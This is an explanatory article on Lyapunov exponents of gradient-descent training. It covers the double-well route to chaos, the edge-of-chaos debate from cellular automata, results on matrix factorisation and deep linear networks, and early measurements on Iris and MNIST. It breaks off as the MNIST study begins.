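# Lyapunov exponents of neural network training: do they locate the edge of chaos, and do networks generalise best there?

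## What is a Lyapunov exponent, and what is meant by the edge of chaos?

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which two almost identical trajectories of a dynamical system move apart or draw together. A dynamical system is any set of quantities with a rule for how they change, such as the weather or a swinging pendulum. When the exponent is positive, a tiny initial difference grows until the two trajectories no longer resemble each other. This sensitivity is the best-known mark of chaos. The edge of chaos is the boundary where the largest exponent changes sign.

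Training a neural network is also a dynamical system, because each training step applies a rule that turns the current weights into the next ones. So we can ask whether two nearly identical training runs separate, how fast, and whether this is related to how good the finished network is.

### Training as an iterated map

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights: a handful in toy examples, many billions in large language models. The training loss L(w) measures how badly the network with weights w does on the training examples, so lower is better. The gradient ∇L(w) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a step the opposite way:

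w → w − η∇L(w)

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, treats this rule as a map whose state is the full list of weights, and compares it to a marble sliding down a landscape through a thick fluid, with η as the time between successive positions. We call this the training map. In full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step, the map has no randomness once the starting weights are set. Most practical training estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the examples, called a minibatch, which adds randomness at every step.

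The Jacobian of a map is the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For the training map, it is I − ηH, where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. One training step therefore turns a small change v in the weights into (I − ηH)v. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions, and along a direction with curvature h, the step multiplies the change by 1 − ηh.

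Suppose η = 0.1. Where h = 5, the factor is 0.5, so the distance between two neighbouring runs halves at each step. Where h = 25, the factor is −1.5, so the runs separate and swap sides at each step. Along a flat direction, the factor is 1. Where the loss curves downward, say with h = −5, the factor is 1.5, so neighbouring runs can separate for a while even at a modest learning rate. The largest eigenvalue of H is called the sharpness. When it exceeds 2/η, the step overshoots by enough to push runs apart.

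All of this concerns the training data. Test accuracy is the share of unseen examples that a trained network gets right. The generalisation gap is the difference between its performance on the training data and on unseen data. A network that gets 100% of its training examples and 92% of unseen ones right has a gap of 8 points, while one that scores 80% and 79% has a gap of only 1 point but is less accurate on unseen data. "Generalises best" could mean having the highest test accuracy or the smallest gap, and neither is the same as training fastest.

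### From one step to a long-run average

The Hessian changes as the weights move, so a perturbation meets a different matrix at every step, stretching here and shrinking there. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of that growth:

λ = lim (1/n) ln(‖vₙ‖ / ‖v₀‖), as the number of steps n goes to infinity

where v₀ is an infinitesimal change at the start and vₙ is what has become of it n steps later. Suppose a perturbation doubles on every odd step and shrinks to 0.4 of its length on every even one. Each pair of steps multiplies it by 0.8, and the exponent is ½ ln 0.8, about −0.11. The runs draw together on average even though half of the steps push them apart. With an exponent of +0.1 per step, a difference of one part in a hundred million grows to order one in about 184 steps.

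The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced Lyapunov exponents to study the stability of changing solutions of differential equations. According to *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008), they became a practical test for chaos only in the late 1970s. "The exponent" on its own usually means the largest one.

There are others, as many as there are weights. Clark (2026), in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, gives the standard definition. Multiply together the Jacobians of all n steps. The resulting matrix turns a tiny ball of starting points into an ellipsoid, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the factors by which the ball has stretched or shrunk along each axis of the ellipsoid. The exponents are the long-run averages of their logarithms:

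λᵢ = lim (1/n) ln σᵢ

Together, the exponents form the Lyapunov spectrum. Researchers mostly study the largest, because almost any small displacement has some component along the fastest-growing direction, and after enough steps that component dominates. The full spectrum holds more information. For example, the sum of the k largest exponents is the rate at which k-dimensional volumes grow, and researchers use such sums to estimate the dimension of an attractor, the set of states a system settles into.

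The size of a Lyapunov exponent depends on whether it is measured per step or per unit of time. Clark divides by elapsed time rather than the number of steps, so that results at different time steps are comparable. In gradient descent the learning rate acts as the time step, so an exponent of 0.02 per step is 2 per unit of training time at η = 0.01, but only 0.2 at η = 0.1. The sign is the same under either convention, but a plot of the exponent's size against learning rate can look quite different.

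The limit in these formulas is harder to apply to training. A theorem of Valery Oseledets ensures that the limit exists, and is the same for typical trajectories, when the system keeps revisiting a stable distribution of states. A training run instead starts from random weights, moves towards low loss, often under a changing learning rate, and stops. We can therefore measure only a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, which is the same average over a limited number of steps. Its value depends on where the run started and which part of the run we measure.

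Even if training could run forever, the infinite-time limit might be the wrong quantity to measure. When a run converges to a minimum, the early steps stop affecting the average, and the exponents depend only on the Hessian at that minimum. Each step there multiplies a perturbation along a flat direction by exactly 1, which gives an exponent of zero. A converged run can therefore have a largest exponent of zero, and appear to be at the edge of chaos, just because its minimum has a flat direction.

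### How researchers compute the exponents

To estimate only the largest exponent, one can train two copies of a network from almost identical weights and track the distance between them, periodically rescaling it to its original size so that it stays small. Alternatively, one can follow a single perturbation vector through the Jacobians. Neither method requires the full Hessian H, which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. The second method needs only the product of H with a vector, which standard software can compute directly.

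The rest of the spectrum needs more care. Suppose two directions stretch by factors of 1.5 and 0.5 at each step, and a perturbation starts with equal components along both. After ten steps the first component is 59,049 times the second. Start with several different perturbations and they all end up pointing the same way, so that nothing is left from which to read off the smaller exponents. The usual cure is an algorithm that Benettin, Galgani, Giorgilli and Strelcyn published in 1980:

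1. Choose k perpendicular vectors of length one.
2. Push each of them through the Jacobians of the next few steps.
3. Write the results as the columns of a matrix A and factor it as A = QR, where the columns of Q are again perpendicular with length one and R is upper triangular (zero below the diagonal).
4. Record the logarithms of the absolute values on R's diagonal, replace the old vectors by the columns of Q, and go back to the second step.

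At the end, dividing each running total of logarithms by the number of training steps gives an estimate of the corresponding exponent.

The method works because it tracks volumes. The first diagonal entry of R is the growth of a length, the product of the first two is the growth of an area, and so on. *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) explains in full why, for almost any random choice of starting vectors, the i-dimensional volume they span grows at the rate λ₁ + … + λᵢ. Subtracting successive sums then gives the individual exponents. The same paper calls the algorithm the most common one in use, but says mathematicians do not yet fully understand its sources of error. Older code does the third step with the classical Gram–Schmidt procedure, which makes the vectors perpendicular one after another. *Improved Matlab code for Lyapunov exponents of fractional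 order systems* (2026) recommends QR because it is more reliable when the vectors have become nearly parallel.

The averages of QR logarithms and the logarithms of the singular values are different quantities over any finite run. They agree only in the long run, as *On the Stability of the Euler-Poisson Dark-Fluid Model* (2026) points out for a model in cosmology. Two groups could therefore report different "finite-time spectra" for the same 500 training steps without either having made a mistake.

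### When does a positive exponent mean chaos?

A positive Lyapunov exponent indicates chaos only when the motion stays bounded. Under the rule x → 2x, two nearby numbers separate at an exponential rate of ln 2 (about 0.69) per step, but the motion is not chaotic because both numbers run off to infinity. If we keep only the part after the decimal point at each step, the rate is still ln 2, but the numbers stay between 0 and 1. The stretched interval then has to overlap itself, and the motion is chaotic because typical trajectories wander without settling into a pattern.

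The runaway case also occurs in gradient descent. On the quadratic loss ½hx² with ηh = 2.5, each step turns x into −1.5x. The exponent is ln 1.5, about 0.41, and the loss grows without limit. The sign of the exponent alone does not distinguish this failed run from one that bounces around inside a bounded region indefinitely.

Chaos theorists have no single agreed definition of chaos. Skokos adopts Robert Devaney's, which requires sensitivity to initial conditions, a system that cannot be split into separate pieces, and periodic orbits arbitrarily close to every point. He says that physicists and applied scientists mostly require only the sensitivity. His own treatment excludes motion that can escape to infinity.

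Hunt and Ott (2015), in *Defining Chaos*, include escape in the definition instead. Their measure, expansion entropy, is the rate at which the system stretches volumes inside a chosen region of the state space, in whichever number of dimensions they grow fastest, minus the rate at which trajectories leave the region. The system is chaotic in that region if its expansion entropy is positive. For the rule x → −1.5x on an interval around zero, lengths grow by a factor of 1.5 per step while the set of starting points that have not yet left shrinks by the same factor, so the two rates cancel and the system is not chaotic.

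Their definition also covers transient chaos, which matters for training. In transient chaos, a region contains a chaotic set that trajectories eventually leave, alongside an ordinary resting point where nearly all of them finish. Nearby trajectories separate exponentially for a limited time and then stop doing so. A long-run exponent would not detect this, but a finite-time exponent might, depending on the time window over which it is measured.

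A negative exponent does not quite guarantee stability either. In 1930 Oskar Perron constructed a system in which infinitesimal perturbations shrink on average although the solution is unstable. This can happen when the Jacobian changes along the trajectory, as it does throughout training. Perron's example is a reason to check a measured exponent against two real runs, though it is rather contrived and hardly a reason to distrust every measurement.

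### Which system is chaotic?

A neural network involves several systems that can each be chaotic, and the literature uses the same terms for all of them. In a feedforward network, a signal passes through a stack of layers, and depth corresponds to time. A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, which it updates at every time step. The network map is the rule that carries the signal forward one layer or one time step while the weights stay fixed. The training map is the rule that updates the weights at each training step.

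Farid describes these processes as nested clocks that run at different speeds. Each training step must run the signal through all the layers to compute the gradient, and the new weights then change the network map for the next step. (A language model has a further clock, which ticks each time it adds a word to its own text.) A transformer, the usual design for language models, has between 6 and about 100 layers, so for the network map, too, only a finite-time exponent makes sense. The textbook definition applies most naturally to a recurrent network, which can run indefinitely. Clark, for example, studies a large recurrent network with random connections, which becomes chaotic once those connections are strong enough.

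The exponent of one of these maps cannot be inferred from another's alone. Suppose, for example, that the hidden state is a single number that the network multiplies by a weight a at every time step, and that a is trained with the loss ½(a − 1.2)². The loss is minimised at a = 1.2, where the network map has exponent ln 1.2, about +0.18, so signals grow exponentially. The curvature of the loss is 1, so the training map has exponent ln|1 − η|, which is about −0.69 at a learning rate of η = 0.5, and training converges. The two exponents can be adjusted independently, because the target value 1.2 affects only the first and the learning rate affects only the second.

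In real networks, gradients pass backwards through the same layer-to-layer derivatives that make up the network map's Jacobian, so a map that stretches signals violently tends to produce very large gradients too. This gives some reason to expect the network map's exponent and the training exponent to be correlated. They are still different quantities, though, and a result about signals at the edge of chaos does not establish the same result for training runs.

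### Where the phrase comes from

The term "edge of chaos" predates all the work on training discussed here. Teuscher (2022), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, credits the physicist Norman Packard with coining it in the late 1980s, in work on cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. The cells all update at once, following a table that lists the new state for every possible pattern of neighbours.

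Langton (1990), in *Computation at the Edge of Chaos*, wanted a single parameter he could vary to move through the huge space of such tables. He picked one state as "quiescent" and defined λ as the fraction of table entries that lead to any other state. This λ is not a Lyapunov exponent, although the two share a symbol. One computes it by counting entries in the table, without running the automaton.

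Langton then ran automata with randomly filled tables on a ring of 128 cells with four states each. At a setting of 0.20, the activity settled into a simple pattern within about ten steps. It took almost 1,000 steps to settle at 0.45 and around 12,000 at 0.50, while at 0.75 the ring looked random after a single step. At intermediate settings, long-lived structures drifted across the ring and collided. In a larger survey of two-dimensional automata, he found that cells shared the most information at the same intermediate settings.

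Langton argued that computation requires storing information, sending it elsewhere and letting it interact with other information. A frozen system stores information but does not transmit it, and in a fully chaotic one each cell behaves as though it were independent of its neighbours. He therefore hypothesised that the transition between the two is the best place for computation to arise. He acknowledged that different tables made the transition at different settings, and that many jumped straight from order to disorder with no interesting region in between.

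Packard had already tested a version of the idea in 1988. The fullest account of the experiment comes from its critics, Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*. Packard used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates in a population and recombines and mutates them, to evolve automata that end with all 1s if more than half of the cells start as 1s, and with all 0s otherwise. This is hard for an automaton because each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of three neighbours on either side. Packard located the transition to chaos by measuring how fast a small difference spreads across the cells, which is related to the Lyapunov exponent but not identical to it. The transition was near settings of 0.25 and 0.80, and after 100 generations the evolved rules had gathered near 0.24 and 0.83. Packard concluded that evolution selects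 rules near the transition to chaos when the task requires complex computation.

Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber ran a similar experiment 30 times, with 100 rules in each population, and got very different results. Their rules gathered around 0.43 and 0.57. Their shorter companion paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, reports that roughly two thirds of Packard's final rules lay in bands around the transition, compared with 5 of their own 3,000.

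They also argued that the rules should stay away from the transition, because the task treats 0s and 1s alike. A good rule should therefore have about as many 1s as 0s in its table, which means a setting near 0.5. The best rule they tested, designed by hand years earlier, has a setting of exactly 0.5 and scored about 0.98 on their measure, while no evolved rule scored above 0.95. On Packard's plot, 0.5 lies in the middle of the chaotic zone, but this rule does not behave chaotically.

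The failed reproduction has its own weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain every detail of the original set-up and never established what caused the difference, though they suspected extra sources of randomness in Packard's algorithm. Some of the clustering near 0.5 is also drift. The population moved there even when they switched selection off, because the great majority of possible tables are about half 1s. The symmetry argument does not depend on any of this and is more damaging, because it shows that the task itself determines the best setting, wherever the transition is. The companion paper adds that none of this disproves a link between computation and phase transitions, and that nobody had stated the hypothesis precisely enough to test.

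The online notebook entry *The Edge of Chaos* (updated 2025) makes the broader objection that evolution rewards actions that help the organism, rather than rewarding a nervous system for carrying information or being flexible in the abstract. A gut bacterium, for example, needs to digest lactose, whatever the state of the information flow in its genes. The objection also applies to machine learning, because gradient descent lowers a loss on particular examples. Showing that being near a transition helps with that, or with new examples afterwards, requires measuring performance separately from the dynamics.

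### Two questions

For neural networks, there are therefore two questions. The first is whether the exponent of the training map changes sign at the learning rate where training stops working, or does so earlier, later, or at no consistent point. The second is whether the network performs best on unseen data at the learning rate where the exponent changes sign. A yes to the first would not settle the second, because an exponent could detect unstable training perfectly and still be useless for choosing a learning rate.

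## How does gradient descent become chaotic as the learning rate rises?

On a quadratic loss, the exponent of the training map changes sign at exactly the learning rate where training stops converging. The loss L(x) = ½hx², with h > 0, is a parabola with curvature h and its minimum at zero. Its gradient is hx, so each step with learning rate η multiplies both x and the difference between two runs by 1 − ηh. The run converges only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which means ηh < 2. When ηh is below 1, x moves towards the minimum from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots at every step but lands closer each time, and above 2 it lands further away each time.

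At a learning rate η, gradient descent is stable only if the curvature stays below 2/η. With many weights, this limit applies to the sharpness, which is the curvature in the most curved direction, because that direction becomes unstable first. Researchers call this limit the edge of stability.

For a quadratic loss with curvature h and learning rate η, the Lyapunov exponent is ln|1 − ηh|, which crosses zero at ηh = 2. The edge of stability, the sign change of the exponent and the divergence boundary therefore all occur at the same learning rate. The map is linear, so gradient descent is not chaotic on either side of that boundary. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (2026) describes the study of how gradient descent changes with the learning rate as a classic topic in numerical analysis, in which eigenvalues fully determine the behaviour for quadratic losses, but the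 behaviour is much more complicated for other losses. Gradient descent can become chaotic only if the curvature varies from place to place.

### The double well

The simplest example with all the relevant behaviour is the double well,

V(w) = w⁴/4 − w²/2

which has minima at w = 1 and w = −1 and a hump between them at w = 0. Its curvature is 3w² − 1, so it is 2 at both minima and −1 on top of the hump.

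This is also, up to constants, the loss of a very small neural network. The network multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, and training should bring the product to 1, with loss ½(uv − 1)². If u and v start equal, they stay equal, and their common value w follows gradient descent on the double well.

The training map and its derivative are

f(w) = (1 + η)w − ηw³ and f′(w) = 1 + η − 3ηw²

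With a single weight there is a single exponent, the long-run average of ln|f′(w)| along the run. (The absolute value belongs inside the logarithm. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, use the same example but print it outside, and that formula could never give a negative exponent.)

In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) works out most of the regimes exactly. The table covers only runs that start with |w| below √(1 + 2/η), because runs that start further out diverge.

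| Learning rate η | Long-run behaviour | Exponent per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | settles at a minimum | ln\|1 − 2η\|, negative |
| 1 to 1.236 | alternates between two values in one well | ½ ln\|9 − 2(1 + η)²\|, negative |
| 1.236 to 1.302 | cycles of 4, 8, 16, … values | negative, touching zero at each doubling |
| 1.302 to 1.598 | chaos within one well, with periodic windows | positive outside the windows |
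| 1.598 to 2 | chaos across both wells, with periodic windows | positive outside the windows |
| exactly 2 | chaos over the whole interval from −√2 to √2 | ln 3, about 1.10 |
| above 2 | almost every start diverges | no bounded motion to average over |

Below η = 1, the run converges to a minimum, where f′ = 1 − 2η. The Lyapunov exponent is about −0.22 at η = 0.1, falls to minus infinity at η = 0.5, where the derivative is zero, and returns to about −0.22 at η = 0.9. The loss falls at every step only up to η ≈ 0.828. Between 0.828 and 1, the loss can rise on some steps, but the run still converges.

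At η = 1 the product of learning rate and curvature reaches 2 at both minima, and they become unstable. On a parabola the run would now blow up. Here an iterate that overshoots outwards lands on a steep wall, which throws it back to the inner side, where the curvature is lower and the correction gentler. It ends up alternating between the two values

w± = ½(√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η))

The shape of the loss determines whether a run stays bounded like this. For example, the curvature of ½w² + w⁴ rises on both sides of the minimum, so a run diverges as soon as the learning rate passes the threshold.

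The two-value cycle is stable while f′(w₊)f′(w₋) = 9 − 2(1 + η)², the factor that multiplies a small difference over one full cycle, lies between −1 and 1. Because a cycle takes two steps, the Lyapunov exponent is half the logarithm of the factor's absolute value. The factor falls from 1 at η = 1, through 0 at η ≈ 1.121, to −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236, where the cycle loses stability in the same way that the minimum did. The iterate overshoots each of the two values, landing on alternate sides on successive visits, and a cycle of four values replaces the cycle of two. This period doubling repeats, producing cycles of eight values, then sixteen, and so on. Each cycle is stable over a range of learning rates narrower than the last by a factor that approaches the Feigenbaum constant, about 4.669, so infinitely many doublings occur before η ≈ 1.3023.

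Beyond that value, there are learning rates at which the iterate never repeats and the exponent is positive. There are also infinitely many ranges of learning rates where the exponent is negative. At η = 1.453, for instance, the run settles on a cycle of three values, near 0.75, 1.23 and 0.33. So if the edge of chaos is defined as the learning rate at which the exponent changes sign, it is a single value only if we mean the first change.

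At η = 2 we can solve the map by substituting w = √2 cos θ, because each step then turns cos θ into −cos 3θ. Each step triples the angle, so a small difference in angle grows threefold and the exponent is ln 3. At this learning rate, the loss averages 0.125 above its minimum, half the height of the hump.

### Sharpness above 2/η without chaos

At η = 1.1, just past the edge of stability, the iterate alternates between w ≈ 1.116 and w ≈ 0.815. The learning rate times the curvature is about 3.01 at the first point and 1.09 at the second, with an average of 2.05. The sharpness is therefore slightly above 2/η on average, and someone tracking it might conclude that neighbouring runs are drifting apart.

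At η = 1.1, the exponent is about −0.86. A small difference between neighbouring runs doubles at the sharp point (the factor is 1 − 3.01 = −2.01) but shrinks to 9% of its size at the flat point (1 − 1.09 = −0.09), so one full cycle multiplies it by 0.18. The exponent is the average of the logarithm of |1 − ηh|, so a step with ηh close to 1 can offset a lot of stretching at other steps. Neighbouring runs even converge faster at η = 1.1 than at η = 0.9, where the minimum is still stable and the exponent is −0.22.

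An exponent's distance from zero is a poor measure of how far the learning rate is from chaos. As η increases from 0.5, the exponent rises to zero at η = 1, falls to minus infinity at η = 1.121, and returns to zero at η = 1.236, all before chaos begins.

### Three different learning rates

In the double well, the edge of stability is at η = 1, the edge of chaos is about 30% higher, near η = 1.302, and the divergence boundary is at η = 2, double the edge of stability.

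The last of these thresholds, divergence, depends on where training starts. A run that starts at w = 2 stays bounded only if 4 < 1 + 2/η, so it diverges once η exceeds 2/3. This is below the other two thresholds, so the run can diverge at a learning rate where both minima are still stable. The three thresholds come in their usual order when training starts near the minima, but may not otherwise.

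The edge of chaos also depends on the definition of chaos. In *From Stability to Chaos*, Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023) analyse an equivalent map for the quantity z = η(w² − 1) and prove that it passes through five phases, with boundaries at 0.828, 1, an unknown value a* and 2. Their chaotic phase requires Li–Yorke chaos, which means, among other things, that the map has cycles of every length. They conjecture, but do not prove, that a* is the smallest learning rate at which a point where the map has zero derivative returns to itself after three steps, about 1.45. By this standard, chaos begins later than the first positive exponent and includes the window at 1.453, where typical runs settle on a short cycle and the exponent is negative. I think the exponent is the more useful criterion for training because it describes what a typical run does, whereas Li–Yorke chaos can be confined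 to starting points that a random initialisation would never hit.

Chen and colleagues apply their theorem to phase retrieval (recovering a signal from the magnitudes of measurements) and to two-layer networks that square their hidden signals and keep the output layer fixed. In both cases they assume orthogonal training inputs, which splits the problem into separate one-dimensional maps. Their simulations show similar phases without that assumption.

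### Matrix factorisation

The double well describes the two-weight network only if u and v start equal. Without that restriction, the settings with zero loss form a curve, uv = 1, along which the network computes the same function. The loss is flat along this curve, so a run that converges to it has a largest exponent of zero.

Liang and Montúfar, in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, study the general version, in which u and v are vectors and the loss is ½(u·v − y)² for a target number y. For almost every start, they find the exact learning rate below which gradient descent converges to a minimum and above which it does not:

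η_c = min{ 1/|y|, 8 / (s + √(s² − 16y(u·v − y))) }, where s = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖²

The first term is the edge of stability at the flattest minimum, and the second depends on the starting weights. For y = 1 and u = v = 2, the formula gives 2/3, which matches the value for the double well.

When the learning rate is below 1/|y|, every neighbourhood of a start on the boundary of the region that converges, however small, contains starts that lead to minima of any size from the smallest possible upwards, and others that end at the saddle point where all the weights are zero. Some of these outcomes occur only for exceptional starts that random sampling would miss. Even without them, the sharpness at the end of training can take any value from that of the flattest minimum up to 2/η. Knowing the initial weights more precisely therefore does not help to predict which minimum training will find near the boundary.

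Liang and Montúfar also prove that the training map has topological entropy of at least log 3. Topological entropy is the exponential rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length N, so this number grows at least about as fast as 3ᴺ. This happens because, near the boundary, the map stretches a region of weight space and folds it so that it covers itself three times.

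High entropy does not imply that a typical run has a positive Lyapunov exponent. Entropy depends on every trajectory, including those that stay on the boundary forever, but almost all runs that start inside the region converge. A run that starts close to the boundary may show transient chaos before it converges.

Without regularisation, the boundary of the convergence region is smooth, apart from exceptional starting weights. Liang and Montúfar add the usual penalty on large weights, (λ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), where λ sets its strength, and prove that this makes the boundary self-similar if η(|y| + λ) ≤ 1 and ηλ ≤ ½. After removing the problem's symmetries, they estimate the boundary's dimension at 1.249, between that of a smooth curve (1) and a surface (2). This is surprising because people often add such a penalty to make training better behaved. The fractal lies in the space of starting weights,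 so it is separate from those that other researchers have found in the space of learning rates.

The results extend to factorising a matrix when the columns of the starting matrices satisfy certain orthogonality conditions, as they do when both matrices are multiples of the identity. The problem then splits into independent copies of the vector version. For general starting matrices, there are experiments but no proof.

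### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with nothing nonlinear in between. It can represent only linear functions, but because the loss depends on a product of weights, its training is nonlinear. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, train such networks to reproduce a target matrix. They show that the flattest minimum has sharpness

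L σ^(2 − 2/L)

where L is the number of layers and σ is the target's largest singular value, that is, the strength of its strongest component. With L = 2 and σ = 1 this gives 2, the curvature of the double well.

Each component of the target has its own threshold of this form. In one of their experiments, a three-layer network learns a target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. The corresponding thresholds are learning rates of about 0.0309, 0.0331 and 0.0356. Each time the learning rate passes a threshold, one more component starts to alternate between two values, while those with smaller singular values still converge. A large network can therefore oscillate in a few directions and learn normally in the others.

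Ghosh and colleagues prove only that the two-value cycle exists. The later doublings and the chaos appear in their simulations of a three-layer network. Their proof assumes that the layers' singular vectors line up with each other and with the target's, and it describes the limit in which the layers have become equally strong. *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (2026) proves that runs converge to a two-value cycle in a broader class of problems where the minima form a continuous surface, under stated assumptions and only for learning rates slightly above the threshold. The size of the oscillation grows as the square root of the amount by which the learning rate exceeds the threshold, as it does in the double well.

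The results of Ghosh and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Liang and Montúfar because they concern different learning rates. Ghosh and colleagues find that large learning rates push the layers towards equal strength and hence towards the flattest minimum. The layers even out through sustained oscillation, which requires a learning rate too high for even the flattest minimum to be stable. Liang and Montúfar find no simple preference for flat or balanced minima. They prove that, below that threshold, where runs still converge, it is unpredictable which minimum a run will reach.

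Ghosh and colleagues are also cautious about extending their results to ordinary networks. A deep linear network has no bad local minima, so a run that oscillates across a valley of the loss has nowhere to escape to and keeps oscillating. Nonlinear networks often have directions of negative curvature even where training ends up, and a run can leave along one of them and stop oscillating.

### Losses with fine ripples

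Chaos can also come from small-scale roughness. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, consider a loss that adds ripples, whose width and height are both of order ε, to a broad, smooth shape. The ripples hardly change the loss, but their slopes are as large as those of the broad shape and their curvature is of order 1/ε. A learning rate that is small for the broad shape can therefore be much too large for the ripples.

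For this regime they derive an approximate exponent,

λ ≈ m + ln(η/ε)

where m depends on the shape of the ripples and is −ln 2, about −0.69, for the sine wave ε sin(w/ε). In one of their simulations η = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, which gives an exponent of about 10.8 per step. A tiny difference between two runs would grow some 50,000-fold in a single step. Both runs nevertheless hover around the bottom of the broad valley, spread out as though someone had added random noise to the gradient. So an enormous exponent can be compatible with a low loss, if the chaos is confined to small scales.

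The derivation assumes that the iterate already moves across many ripples, so the formula is less reliable near the onset of chaos. For sine-shaped ripples, the formula puts the exponent's sign change at η = 2ε, which is only the edge of stability at the bottom of a ripple. In Kong and Tao's simulation, with a broad shape of w⁴/4, the iterate cycles between two values at η = 2.5ε and becomes chaotic only from about 3.5ε. The chaos first stays within a single ripple, then spreads across the valley at slightly higher learning rates.

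Their proof of Li–Yorke chaos covers only the case of a single weight. They also used full-batch gradient descent to train a small network, with 16 hidden units, to predict the noise made by aerofoils. At a learning rate of 0.0005 the network converged, and at 0.02 its weights kept fluctuating. The fluctuation is consistent with their theory, but it could also come from the double well's route to chaos, which needs no ripples. It is still an assumption that the losses of real networks have the fine structure the theory requires.

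### From one training example to real images

*Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (Kalra, He and Barkeshli, 2023) traces the route to chaos from a toy model to real data. The toy model is a two-layer linear network trained on a single example. Above a critical learning rate η_c, all weights that give zero loss are unstable, and training runs gather on a line segment along which the error and the sharpness oscillate together. On this segment, a change of variables turns the update rule into that of the double well, with η/η_c in place of η. In the paper's main example η_c is 0.5, so chaos should begin at a learning rate near 0.65, and motion on the segment should remain bounded up to a learning rate of 1. The simulated network, whose weights need not start on the segment, diverged above about 0.8.

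In this toy model, the loss stops falling once the oscillation begins. In larger networks, the loss usually continues to fall because training is still stable in many other directions.

They then trained two-layer linear networks on 5,000 random examples and plotted the values that the sharpness takes late in training against the learning rate. The plot clearly showed the period doublings. When they used 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, there was no clear sequence of doublings. The sharpness filled dense bands and fluctuated slowly, with correlations over long times. Rapid oscillations resembling period doubling appeared only at higher learning rates.

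Part of the difference comes from the data. In random data all directions are about equally strong, whereas images have a few strong directions and a long tail of weaker ones. When Kalra and colleagues gave random data a similar tail, the dense bands appeared there too. Nonlinearity had the same effect on some synthetic tasks, where linear networks showed the doublings but nonlinear ones showed only bands.

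Liang and Montúfar saw something similar when they trained a three-layer nonlinear network on two classes of CIFAR-10. At moderate learning rates, the final sharpness followed a smooth curve close to 2/η. At higher rates, small changes in the learning rate made it jump between almost all values below 2/η. This is good evidence that the outcome of training is sensitive, but it does not give the rate at which neighbouring runs separate. The dense bands are even more ambiguous. Slow drift or many overlapping oscillations could produce them as well as chaos, so one has to measure the Lyapunov exponent to tell these apart.

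## What do Lyapunov exponents measured on real training runs show?

When small networks are trained at large learning rates, nearly identical runs separate exponentially, at least early in training. Most of the direct evidence comes from one group of physicists in Palma de Mallorca. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024) worked out the method on a network with 83 weights in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, and two of them later applied it to networks with up to about 790,000 weights.

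At a given learning rate, the method has five steps:

1. Draw random starting weights for the network.
2. Make several copies, changing every weight in each copy by a random amount of at most ε = 10⁻⁸.
3. Train the original and the copies separately by full-batch gradient descent. After every epoch (one pass through the training data, which here means one step), add up the absolute differences between each copy's weights and the original's.
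4. Find the part of training over which the average of these distances grows exponentially, and measure the rate.
5. Repeat from many random starts and average the rates.

For a single start, the estimate is

Λ = (1/τ) ln(d(τ) / d(0))

where d is the distance averaged over the copies and τ is the epoch at which the exponential growth stops. Full-batch training keeps this simple, because the perturbation is then the only difference between the runs. A change of 10⁻⁸ is too small for the 32-bit numbers that machine-learning software uses by default, since neighbouring values just above 1 are about 10⁻⁷ apart, so the runs need 64-bit arithmetic.

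### A network with 83 weights

Danovski and colleagues trained their network on the Iris dataset, which contains four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. They used 120 flowers for training and 30 for testing.

At a learning rate of 0.01, the loss fell steadily and the copies drifted slowly apart, with no exponential phase. This was true for every perturbation size they tried, from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻². They think the loss function is the most likely cause. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, can keep falling after the network has classified everything correctly, as long as the network's outputs keep growing. The weights therefore keep moving outwards, which carries neighbouring runs apart. When they instead perturbed a network that had already trained for 4,000 epochs, the distance between copies mostly stayed level or shrank slowly, as one would expect if the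 loss is flat in many directions.

At a learning rate of 1, most starts had a phase within the first 200 epochs when the distance between copies grew exponentially. The exponent averaged about 0.33 per epoch over 500 starts with five copies each. The loss fluctuated but still ended close to zero. Late in training, the distance between copies often oscillated with a short period, which suggests that these runs had settled into something like the stable cycles of the double well.

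At a learning rate of 5, the network did little better than guessing. Its loss switched between an almost regular cycle of three values and irregular bursts that involved only a few of the weights. Using only the loss curve, the group looked for exponential separation within one burst and found it from some points on the curve but not from many others.

The gap between training loss and test loss seemed larger at a learning rate of 1 than at 0.01, but test accuracy was no lower. With 30 test flowers, one mistake changes accuracy by more than 3 percentage points, so this experiment could not have detected a modest effect on generalisation.

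### Handwritten digits

The larger study, by Jiménez-González and colleagues, used MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Their main network had 50,890 weights and one hidden layer of 64 units with the tanh activation function, which keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1. For every learning rate, they trained the network from 50 starts and from five perturbed copies of each, making 300 runs.

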